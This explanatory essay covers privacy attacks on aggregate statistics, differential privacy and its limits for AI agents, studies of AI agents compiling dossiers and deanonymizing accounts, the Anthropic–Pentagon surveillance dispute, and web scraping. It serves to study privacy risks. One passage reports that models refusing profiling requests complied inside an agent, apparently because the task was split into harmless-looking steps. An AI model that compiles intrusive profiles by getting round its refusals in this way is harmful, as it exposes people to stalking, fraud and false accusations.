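*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why approximate counts can reveal who is ill. Suppose there are 1,000 people and each answer may be off by up to 50. The attacker asks how many people are ill in every possible group, then writes down any list of who is ill that fits all the answers to within 50. A list that was wrong about more than 200 people would have to make the same mistake about more than 100 of them, such as calling them healthy when they are ill. The attacker has asked about exactly that group. Its true count is over 100 but the list puts it at zero, and no answer can be within 50 of both. Any list that fits all the answers is therefore right about at least 800 people.

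A set of 1,000 people contains 2 to the power of 1,000 possible groups, too many for anyone to ask about. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version that needs a number of random questions roughly proportional to the number of people. It works as long as the errors are well below the square root of that number, which is about 32 for 1,000 people and 1,000 for a million people, or 0.1% of them. Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

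They add that blocking reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. For example, if a hospital answered every question from a random half of its records, an attacker could never recover the other half but might recover everything about the patients in the sampled half.

The US Census Bureau tested this danger by attacking its own statistics from 2010. According to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, the attack took few resources and worked much better than the bureau's scientists had expected. The result persuaded the bureau to use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

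### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. Take two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's record. A system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[output in S, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in S, without it] + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a person's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. The δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails, and it may be zero.

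Systems usually meet this condition by adding random noise. The payroll system could count any salary above $200,000 as $200,000, so that no one person's salary can change a total by more than that. At ε = 0.1, the noise would typically be about $200,000 / 0.1, or $2 million. With that much noise, subtracting one total from another reveals nothing useful about a salary of $72,000, but the total for 40 people is also worthless. For a firm with 40,000 employees and a payroll of $2.6 billion, the same noise is an error of less than 0.1%. Differential privacy therefore works for statistics about large groups but not for questions about one person.

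Differential privacy protects people less than they sometimes assume, because it limits only what each person's own record adds to a study's results. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance may cost more whether or not that smoker took part.

### Adding up the loss

Two composition rules give an upper limit on the total loss from many answers. Under basic composition, the losses add up. If a system answers k questions at ε each, the total is at most kε, and the δs add up in the same way. For a hundred questions at ε = 0.1, the total is at most 10.

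That sum assumes every answer gives away as much as it can and points towards the same conclusion. In practice some noisy answers will point the wrong way and partly cancel the others. Advanced composition takes advantage of this by accepting a small extra chance of failure, δ′. The total ε is then at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 100 questions at ε = 0.1, with δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the first term is 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51), or about 4.80. The second is 10 × 0.105, or about 1.05. The total is about 5.9 instead of 10.

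Both limits are valid, so a system can use whichever is lower. With these settings, the simple sum is lower for up to 28 questions. Zhang (2026) points out in *From One Query to Many* that advanced composition never gives the lower limit once ε reaches about 0.69 per answer, and many private question-answering systems built on language models are above that.

A total of 10 is a weak guarantee. It allows one person's record to make some result 22,000 times as likely, while 5.9 allows a factor of about 350. Zhang also calculates how well an attacker could test whether a particular record is in the data. At ε = 1, with δ at zero, the attacker's rate of correct detections can exceed the rate of false alarms by at most 46 percentage points. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.99 points, which rules out almost nothing, though real attacks may still do badly at that setting for other reasons.

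A privacy budget caps the total amount that a system's answers can reveal. If the payroll system has a budget of 2 and each answer uses 0.1, it can answer 20 questions and must refuse the 21st, even if that question is as innocent as the first. The limit holds whatever the user already knows, so the system doesn't have to foresee what the user might infer, which is where the librarian's judgement can fail. Answers that reveal more also use more of the budget, whereas a plain cap on requests counts every question equally.

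Honest questions use up the privacy budget too, and the mathematics doesn't determine how large that budget should be. Even comparing two guarantees is hard enough that the US standards agency published a guide to it, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

### Where the budget breaks down for an AI model

The Census Bureau holds a fixed set of records and controls every statistic it publishes from them. An assistant that looks up a teacher's employer and running route on the open web has no such dataset. Pages appear and disappear, and nobody can say what the web would look like without her record. The assistant can't add noise either, because a randomly altered employer would be a false statement about her. If it reports her true employer, the privacy loss has no finite bound (ε) under differential privacy.

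No single assistant controls what a user finds out. A user who has used up the privacy budget with one can go to another, or to a search engine. Differential privacy can limit the total privacy loss even when several data holders don't coordinate. If two hospitals each publish statistics at ε = 1 about the same patient, the total privacy loss is at most 2. But this works only if every holder adds noise, and ordinary web pages have none.

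It is also unclear what the budget should count. Most of the systems that Zhang surveys protect one document at a time. If a patient has 20 documents in the collection, a guarantee of ε = 10 per document becomes a limit of 200 for the patient. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists several places to enforce a limit, including the database query, the tool call, the note saved to memory and the whole sequence of actions. It finds no agreement on which is right, and says the most important technical gap in the field is the lack of any way to combine the protections at each step into one overall guarantee. Whatever the unit, ε doesn't measure how sensitive a fact is, so revealing someone's HIV status can use no more of the budget than revealing their shoe size.

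### Attempts to build one anyway

Researchers have made the most progress on systems where an AI model answers questions from a private collection of documents, because the operator controls both the data and the answers. The simplest of these systems limit the privacy loss, ε, only for each answer separately. If ε is 10 per answer, the limit for 100 answers is 1,000, and Zhang shows that even the best general composition rule hardly lowers that total.

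*Private-RAG* (2025) sets a total budget for a whole series of questions. In the version Zhang describes, each document has its own budget. The system deducts from that budget whenever the document is relevant to a question and stops using the document once the budget is gone, so the total stays within the limit however many questions arrive. According to *ScoreShield* (2026), this approach can answer 100 questions under a total ε of 10. But documents that are relevant to many questions soon become unavailable. Zhang calculates that if each document can be used only once, one that is relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of being gone after about 70 questions. One that is relevant to a quarter of them lasts fewer than three. A doctor who keeps asking about the same patient would lose the most useful records first.

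Another way to limit the total is to add the noise once and reuse the result. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, consider an agent that sends a user's medical readings to an outside service. If the agent adds fresh noise each time, the service can ask repeatedly and average the answers to estimate the true readings. In their tests, making 16 requests instead of one cut the error in that estimate from 21.8% to 6.2%, close to the fourfold reduction that theory predicts for 16 independent answers. Their system adds noise to each reading at the start and gives the same noisy number every time, so further requests give the service no new information. It also calculates derived values, such as body mass index, from the noisy numbers. The method assumes that the agent can recognise every sensitive value in advance, and it suits numbers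 much better than facts such as an address.

Other recent proposals budget for different things. *Profile-DP* (2026) sets a total for releasing a user's profile to a personalised model, and has to be compared with methods that budget per token (a word or piece of a word) or per editing operation. *PlanTwin* (2026) limits how many details of any one object an agent may disclose to a model in the cloud. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) returns to bits, capping how many each agent's output may reveal about that agent's private data. It also shows that a chain of agents can leak far more than the individual caps suggest.

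Loss may not build up steadily either. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 conversations between agents for up to 20 turns and recorded when each first gave away something it should have protected. About 62% of these first disclosures came between the first turn and the third, and later turns added little. The study counted secrets that agents disclosed outright, so its results apply less to facts that become revealing only in combination. For outright disclosures, a budget that assumed equal loss at every turn would underestimate the loss at the start.

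## What can AI agents now compile about a person?

The open web has no privacy budget, so how much a stranger can learn about someone depends largely on how much searching the stranger can do. Paleka and colleagues measured this by testing their profiling agent on consenting volunteers.

The agent starts with a name and enough detail to tell the person from others with the same name. It then gathers information, checks its guesses against other evidence and writes a dossier. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, lists the agent's sources as social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases. Some of those databases let customers search data from past breaches, so the "open sources" include information that people never chose to publish. The agent had no access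 to closed government or company systems, and the team has not released the agent.

### A contest with private investigators

The researchers hired three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. They gave the investigators and the agent the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, romantic relationships and where each person lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. They answered 55% of the questions correctly, taking about four hours and costing an average of $284 per case. The agent reached the same score for $16. When it kept searching, at an average cost of $70 per person, it answered 78% correctly.

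With every question weighted equally, the investigators got about 48 right and the agent about 69. The agent found fifteen correct answers that none of the investigators had found.

The sample was small, with seven volunteers and three investigators, and the 88 questions were not independent, because a volunteer who had left few traces online would have been hard to investigate on every question. The rules also kept the investigators from interviewing witnesses, visiting places or using some offline sources, which is a large part of what clients pay them for. The result is good evidence that desk research on a person has become much cheaper, but the true ratio could easily be 10 or 30 instead of 18.

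The agent's cost per percentage point rose steeply, from about 29 cents for the first 55 points ($16 in total) to about $2.35 for the next 23 ($54 in total). Someone with a long list of targets would therefore get more for their money by searching for everyone briefly than by searching for a few people thoroughly.

### What people found in their own dossiers

In a larger study, the team compiled dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire, rating the dossier's accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Most of them don't investigate people for a living, but their median guess was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something similar, which would cost $2,160 at $72 an hour.

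The median participant was surprised by 11 of the findings. About 80% found at least one item that shocked them, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Antipov instead describes the same 80% as people who found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to discover. And 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

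One dossier used dates to show that two of a volunteer's relationships had overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair, which they had believed was well hidden. Another volunteer was sure that no website listed their home address and concluded that the agent must have worked it out. Other dossiers identified an anonymous account that someone had used for years, a relative in a psychiatric institution, and a father's disappearance long ago, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about. The last two show a limit of consent, since the volunteers agreed to the study but their relatives did not.

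The 89 participants may not be typical. People with secrets had a reason to stay away, so the study may understate the harm. It may also overstate what an agent can find about everyone else, because people with a lot of material online may have been more curious to take part. About 50 of the 140 never completed the questionnaire.

### One false statement in thirty

Nearly 97% of the participants found at least one error. This is compatible with a high rating for accuracy, because the dossiers are long. When the researchers checked 20 of them in detail, about 3% of the statements were false, and another 2% or so could not be settled either way. Suppose a dossier makes 100 statements and each has an independent 3% chance of being false. The chance that all of them are true is

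0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

so about 95% of such dossiers would contain an error, and 12,800 words leave room for far more than 100 statements.

The agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, which the participant said could destroy a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed for harm could have done major damage. If that share holds across all the dossiers, about one statement in 250 is false and could do major damage (3% × 13% ≈ 0.4%). Readers may miss these statements because, after confirming 20 true ones, they have little reason to doubt the next.

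### Three depths of exposure

Chen and colleagues tested a similar agent earlier in 2026 and sorted what it found into three tiers. The first is information that a page states outright, such as an email address. The second is information that a reader can infer from a single source. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, which is known for that unusual traffic rule. The third is information that emerges only when someone combines several sources, as with the masked acceptance email described earlier.

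Sixty people rated how invasive each tier would feel if a stranger used it, and the ratings rose from tier to tier. They agreed much more about the finished profile than about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all, where their answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

The agent's test subjects were 30 consenting computer scientists, all first authors at a recent conference. It received only each person's name and main affiliation, and the team checked every fact it returned by hand. The averages per person were:

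| | Refused | Time | Facts found | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 3% | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 30% | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% |
| Human experts | – | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% |

The paper's main claim is over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. Of these runs, only the one with GPT-4o was both that fast and that accurate, and it also refused most often. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took slightly longer than the human experts and found about 89 correct facts, compared with their 15, and about seven false ones.

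Academics are easy to profile because they publish their employers, collaborators and careers as part of the job. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, to see how bad exposure could get. Counting facts also gives a paper's title the same weight as a child's school. The $3 profile and the $100 dossier are therefore different products, and the price difference doesn't mean that one team's agent was 30 times as efficient.

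The pattern of refusals is more troubling than the accuracy. Without web search, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70%. With search, neither refused any. This is backwards, because the models can do much more harm with search. Without it, a model has almost no information about an ordinary person, and nearly all the "facts" these models gave were false.

Google's Deep Research mode, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request for a profile. The same model inside Chen and colleagues' agent refused 3%. One likely reason is that the agent split the job into small steps, such as judging whether a snippet of text was relevant, and no single step looked like an investigation. Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation, and Google's product may have had an extra filter. GPT-4o also doesn't quite fit the pattern, as it refused more often inside the agent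 (30%) than when asked directly without search (10%).

### Hiding from an agent

Deleting old accounts and posts doesn't remove everything an AI agent can find about a person. Chen and colleagues found cases in which AI search tools still showed a person's profile, including a phone number, after the original posts were gone. Other people and institutions publish much of the material, and a university, for example, has little reason to take down an old list of prizewinners.

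People can also plant false information online to confuse automated profilers. Chen and colleagues considered this defence, along with instructions that AI companies could give their models and changes that publishers could make so that records are harder to link. One volunteer in the December study tried decoys that included thanking an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changing a birth year and home town on social media, and adjusting the dates of an internship. According to 爱范儿, the agent noted in its finished dossier that the volunteer was engaging in deliberate light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking. This was one person using a few mild decoys, so a more determined effort might do better. But an agent that cross-checks its sources has an advantage, because the decoys have to agree with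 everything else online.

### Starting without a name

Both agents began with a name, but Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started from pseudonymous accounts and tried to work out who owned them. The Netflix attack needed tables of ratings and dates, whereas this method works on ordinary posts. Its best result was 68% recall at 90% precision. Recall is the share of true matches that the system finds, and precision is the share of its claimed matches that are right. Among 1,000 accounts that each had a true match, it would correctly identify 680 and name the wrong person for about 76, since 680 is 90% of 756. The best method without a language model found almost no matches at that precision.

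One of the team's tests linked users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn pages. To check the matches, the researchers needed users whose profiles already pointed from one site to the other. These users were not trying very hard to stay anonymous, and people who do try might be harder to find. The cost was one to four dollars per profile, according to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*.

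A photograph of someone's face may soon also be enough to compile a profile of them. In *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, Lacsina reported in September 2026 that Clearview, a facial-recognition company, was testing a tool that takes a matched photograph and finds the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and online accounts.

### Who becomes worth investigating

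Cheap investigations create new targets, just as the low cost of writing makes bogus compensation claims worthwhile. When an investigation costs $284, the targets are mostly people with money, power or a personal enemy, but at $16, anyone whose secrets are worth more than that to somebody becomes a possible target.

Profiling 10,000 people would cost

10,000 × $284 = $2,840,000

with the investigators and

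10,000 × $16 = $160,000

with the agent, for the same score on the researchers' questions. Suppose a fraudster finds that knowing a victim's family and habits makes a scam work on one person in 100, and takes $5,000 each time. The average gain is $50 per target. Hiring investigators would lose $234 on each, or $2.34 million in all. With the agent, the fraudster makes $34 on each, or $340,000.

Besides money, investigating people on a large scale used to require many workers to cooperate. At four hours each, 10,000 investigations take 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for 20 people. Those workers would know what they were doing, and some might object, quit or talk to a reporter. An operation that runs on agents needs far fewer people to keep quiet.

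Reading the dossiers is still slow. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 53 minutes for one 12,800-word dossier and nearly 9,000 hours for 10,000 of them. Anyone who orders that many will probably have another AI model read them and pick out the interesting people, so nobody may notice errors such as mistaking a cat for a suspicious sister.

Lower prices also help the people being investigated. Someone about to leave a violent partner, or take a job that attracts threats, could pay for a dossier on themselves to see what a stranger would find. Chen and colleagues present their agent as a tool for this kind of audit.

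### The dispute over bought data

Governments have always had the resources to investigate a suspect, but not to investigate everyone. In early 2026, the possibility that AI might let them do so helped cause a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

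American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations from data brokers without a warrant. In a statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He thought the law had not caught up with this. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates.

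The department's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal does not fully answer Amodei. *Carpenter* restricts what the government can compel a phone company to hand over, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether the same limit applies to data that an agency buys. If each purchase is lawful and no law forbids combining the results, a contract for "all lawful purposes" allows the combination. The department has a stronger argument about who should decide. Officials answer to courts and voters, whereas a company can change its policy whenever it likes, and a competitor may be willing to do what that company refuses.

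In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for threats from foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department, and in March added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. That suggests the two sides could have written down a limit on aggregation, though outsiders would find it hard to check compliance.

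Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law. Both rulings were interim and concerned how the government had treated a supplier. Neither settled whether an agency may use AI to combine purchased records about the whole population.

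### Home addresses

A home address or a live feed of someone's location can do serious harm on its own. If a woman has moved to get away from a violent former partner, that partner needs only one answer from a chatbot to find her.

A person's home address is often already for sale on a people-search site, so a chatbot's refusal to provide it won't make it secret. This is the usual defence for sharing it. But some angry people won't bother to find such a site, compare people with the same name and pay a fee, and a chatbot that does all this in seconds removes that obstacle. The chatbot may also give an out-of-date address, which would send the angry person to a stranger's door.

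People need someone else's address for ordinary reasons, such as serving court papers or returning a lost wallet. Often a third party can make the contact. A process server can deliver the papers, and the police can return the wallet, without the requester learning where the other person lives.

### Honest reasons to investigate someone

Much legitimate work consists of compiling facts about a named person. A reporter might check whether the official who awarded a contract has a family tie to the company that won it. An investor will want to know whether a business's founder has a history of bankruptcies. People who were adopted search for their birth parents, and families look for relatives they lost touch with in a war. These searches use the same public records as a stalker's, and cheap agents help most when the searcher could not have afforded a professional. A local newspaper with two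 reporters, for example, gains more from a $16 investigation than a national one with a research department.

Searchers usually differ in how much they need to know. The reporter wants to know about one relationship and one contract, and has no use for the official's running route or a daughter's school. An agent told to find everything will collect those too. Tracing relatives is a harder case, because the searcher wants information the other person may not wish to give. A birth mother, for example, may have told nobody about the child. An assistant could help the searcher register with an adoption contact service, which lets the mother decide whether to reply, instead of producing her address and the names of her other children.

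Using agents for due diligence can be unfair to job applicants. An American employer that buys a background report on an applicant generally needs the applicant's permission, and must provide a copy before using it to reject them, so the applicant can point out mistakes. An employer that quietly has an agent compile a dossier may not think those rules apply, and the applicant may never learn that they were rejected because of an invented accusation.

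The volunteers in the December study disagreed about what assistants should do, even after seeing what an agent could find about them. According to 爱范儿, 42% said an assistant should usually refuse to profile a person, 14% said it should usually help, and the other 44% chose neither. The group was small and had just read their own dossiers, and reporters or adoptees might well have answered differently.

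The researchers want AI companies to prioritize intrusive investigations of ordinary people among the misuses they guard against, and to test for this ability before releasing a model, as companies already do for cyberattacks. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a test should use a complete agent with search switched on. A company that tested only the bare model would have recorded Qwen3 Coder refusing 29 of 30 requests.

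## When does bulk collection of public web pages do harm?

Bulk scraping is the automated copying of web pages or records in large numbers. It can take in millions of pages, whereas an agent that profiles one person may read a few hundred. People may object to scraping because it overloads websites, takes personal information out of the control of the people it describes, or deprives publishers of readers and income. A crawler, the program that does the copying, can cause any one of these harms without the others. For example, a crawler that copies an archive of rainfall records too quickly may knock the site offline without exposing anyone's personal information. Slowly copying a million dating profiles puts little strain on the server but does serious damage to privacy.

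The harms also grow differently. Extra requests have almost no effect until the server runs short of capacity, and then pages stop loading for everyone. Damage to privacy grows with the number of people in the collection, and even faster with the number of facts about each person, because facts can be combined. A publisher's loss depends mainly on how many people read the copy, or an AI-written answer based on it, instead of visiting the original.

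### Load on the server

Suppose a small museum's website has 18,000 pages. Its server can send out 50 pages a second, and readers request five. A crawler that requests one page a second brings the total to six and finishes in five hours, and no reader notices. A crawler that requests 500 pages a second sends all its requests in 36 seconds. The server can spare only 45 pages a second for it, so working through them takes

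18,000 / (50 − 5) = 400 seconds

For most of that time, readers wait minutes for a page or give up.

Both crawlers copy the same pages, so a museum that pays for data by the gigabyte pays the same for each. Slowing down prevents the outage but doesn't reduce the bill, and a crawler that returns every day for a year multiplies the bill by 365. Even slow crawlers can overload the server if there are enough of them. Fifty companies each requesting one page a second would bring the total to 55 requests a second, which is more than the server can handle.

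*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, was using 50% more bandwidth for downloads of images, video and other media than in January 2024, largely because of scrapers. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, so a bot's page view caused about three and a half times as much of that traffic as a person's. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres close to its readers, who tend to want the same popular pages. Crawlers also request pages that nobody has opened in months, and those requests have to travel to a core data centre, which is more expensive.

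Bots also use up the capacity that a site keeps for busy days. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, and some of its connections filled up for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues say that growing bot traffic had left less room for the surge.

The closest figures for 2026 measure different things. In March, around 33% of requests to Wikimedia's APIs, which let programs retrieve data, were unidentified, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). For the web as a whole, Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) cites an estimate by the company 51Degrees that visits from AI harvesting bots had risen by more than 60% in a year. Pogorelec's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) cites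 another company, DataDome, which reported a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter. Both companies sell tools that identify website visitors, so they benefit from alarming numbers, and the sites they measure may not be typical.

In May 2026 scrapers overloaded the service that answers complex queries about Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. Queries timed out for many users, according to the engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). A safeguard against heavy use then also slowed the program that kept the service's data up to date. Engineers restricted the scrapers on a Friday, but the outage lasted all weekend because they had looked for the sources of the overload in a sample of one in 128 requests. On Monday they found a scraper in the full logs that the sample had missed. A program that sent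 one very demanding query a second would appear in such a sample only about 28 times an hour, so counting requests can be a poor way to measure the load a scraper creates.

The log does not record who ran the scrapers. Wikimedia later said that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests to its sites and may have contributed to the outage (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

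Some of the load exists because scrapers have no better way to get the data. Wikimedia offers Wikipedia's text as bulk files, which spares it millions of page requests. In the comments on Mueller and colleagues' article, the editor HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had gone over a decade without offering its images in bulk. Wikimedia's rules at the time asked downloaders to stay below 25 megabits a second. If the average image file is 4 megabytes, copying all 144 million files at that speed would take nearly six years. Mueller replied that scrapers also take material that is already available in bulk, since companies prefer one tool that works on every site. Big companies may not know how much they take. Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams at one company may download the same data.

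### Training crawlers and fetches for users

AI companies send bots to websites for different reasons. OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages for training future models, while its ChatGPT-User opens a page when a ChatGPT user's request requires it. A training crawler tries to cover everything, whether or not anyone is waiting for the result. Fetches for users increase with the number of users and the number of pages an agent opens for each task.

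In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) logged visits to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days in early 2025. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users, made 3,029 visits, and the crawler GPTBot made 1,225. A fetch for a user is easier to defend, because a person wants that page now. But an agent that compares prices across 5,000 shops for one customer puts the same load on those shops as a crawler that requests the same pages at the same speed.

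### Robots.txt and stronger measures

Most websites use robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the site, to tell bots what they may do. A site can ask GPTBot to stay away entirely with two lines, `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /`. It can also close a single folder or ask a bot to wait, say, 30 seconds between pages. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. Obeying it is voluntary, because the file cannot stop a program from downloading a forbidden page, and a program can identify itself by any name.

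Kim and colleagues put three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each for two weeks, to test which bots would obey. Bots obeyed the stricter versions less. Those run by search-marketing firms were the most obedient and search engines' crawlers among the least, with AI assistants and AI data scrapers in between. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. Some of the apparent violations came from impostors using a reputable bot's name. AI bots complied more in an earlier test, which the paper cites. Seven visited the test site, and the six whose companies had promised to obey robots.txt did so. A company's promise may therefore be a fair guide to how its own crawler behaves, but sites are also visited by bots whose operators have made no such promise.

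In November 2026, AnswerIndex checked the 10,000 most popular sites for its *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* and could read the robots.txt file on 6,368 of them. Of those, 16.8% blocked GPTBot, but only 6.7% blocked the bot that finds pages for ChatGPT's search. AnswerIndex had first put the GPTBot figure at 25.2% because it counted sites that denied access to robots.txt as blocking every bot. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat that denial as no restriction.

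*terms.txt* (2026) argues that publishers are using robots.txt as a licence, though it can only express a preference. Several newer measures try to do more. In *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, Castro (2026) describes digital signatures that would let a site confirm which company sent a bot. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, is also experimenting with a long-neglected web code that means "payment required". A site could use it to charge a crawler before providing a page.

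Other measures waste a scraper's time. A tarpit feeds it an endless supply of fake pages. A proof-of-work system makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it gets a page. If the puzzle takes one second, someone who reads ten pages loses ten seconds, while a crawler that collects a million pages needs about 278 hours of computing. The burden is meant to rise with volume. But at five cents an hour, those 278 hours cost only about $14, so the puzzle may discourage a careless hobbyist more than a large AI company.

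Wikimedia's 2026 rules set low limits for anonymous programs and higher ones for programs that identify themselves, while approved volunteer bots are exempt. Heavy commercial users can pay for a separate service. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists a target of halving the time engineers spend fighting scrapers.

### Personal data

Privacy regulators from 12 jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, issued a joint statement on scraping in August 2023, and sixteen signed a follow-up in October 2024. No American regulator signed either. According to *GPA’s Working Group Published Its Concluding Joint Statement on Data Scraping*, a summary of both, personal data that anyone can see online is still subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions, and the sites that host it must protect it from unlawful scraping. The statements do not cover search indexing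 or the scraping of non-personal information.

The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) notes that the follow-up extends these duties beyond social media companies and applies to scraping for AI training. It also says that mass scraping of personal information can be a data breach that a company must report. Here, regulators judge the total differently from its parts. Opening one public profile is not a breach, but using a program to copy every profile may be, even though any visitor could see the same information.

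The regulators accept that some scraping is commercially or socially useful. But they expect sites to allow it only lawfully and under strict contracts, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *16 global DPAs tell social media companies to be mindful*. Such contracts would let a site supervise what a scraper does with the data. They would also give the site a respectable reason to turn away researchers whose findings might embarrass it.

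European law restricts scraping directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, anyone who collects personal data needs a lawful basis, even if the data is already public. A "legitimate interest" can qualify if it outweighs the privacy of the people concerned, who can sometimes demand deletion. The EU's AI Act also bans the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases. Most American privacy law exempts public information, but Illinois law still protects faces and other biometric data. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement that gave a 23% stake in Clearview to people whose photographs the company had scraped.

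Castro, who writes for a think tank that favours access to data, wants the law to regulate harmful outputs, not the collection of public data for training. He points out that American organisations produced 40 notable AI models in 2025 and European ones three. Access to data may partly explain this gap, but the two places also differ in investment and computing power, so it is weak evidence about scraping rules. Sherman (2025), in *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, objects that by calling mass scraping "necessary" for building language models, companies skip the question of whether the models justify the loss of privacy. Rules about outputs also can't help if someone steals or sells the collection itself, because the data then reaches other people without passing through a model.

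### Readers and bargaining power

AI-written answers can satisfy readers who would otherwise have visited the pages those answers draw on. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and simple questions, which tend to produce a summary, may lead to fewer clicks anyway.

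*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an estimate that Google's summaries reduced daily traffic to the Wikipedia articles they affected by about 15%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a University of Washington paper estimates a loss of about 5% of Wikipedia's visits from search engines, though Google disputes that measure. The two percentages are of different totals, so they need not conflict.

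Wikipedia doesn't sell articles or advertising, but it needs readers because some of them become donors and editors. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that about 1.5 billion people read its sites each month, 7.7 million donate and 273,000 edit. If one reader in ten left and the proportions stayed the same, the sites would lose about 770,000 donors and 27,000 editors. The real loss would probably be smaller, since readers who are satisfied with a two-line summary were unlikely to edit an article anyway.

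Commercial publishers can also lose the ability to charge for their work. A model trained on a billion pages barely changes if one small site is missing, so its developer has little reason to pay that site, even though it needs the sites collectively. Blocking crawlers may not help. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that about 75% of top news publishers had blocked AI crawlers at various times since mid-2023, and that their total traffic then fell. Human visits may also have fallen, but that estimate is imprecise. Some publishers lifted their blocks in 2024.

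Wikimedia has more leverage than most sites, and has made paid-access deals with companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* accepts that these deals could just recover costs, but compares them to enclosure, in which landowners fenced off common land for private gain. However, Wikipedia's text is still free to reuse, so the companies are mainly paying for a more convenient way to get it.

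### What American courts have decided

The company hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which workers might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop, and the dispute went to court. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California concluded that copying profiles anyone could see without a password probably did not break the federal law against hacking, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. hiQ eventually lost, although people often cite the case as proof that scraping is legal. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the company settled, accepting a $500,000 judgment against it.

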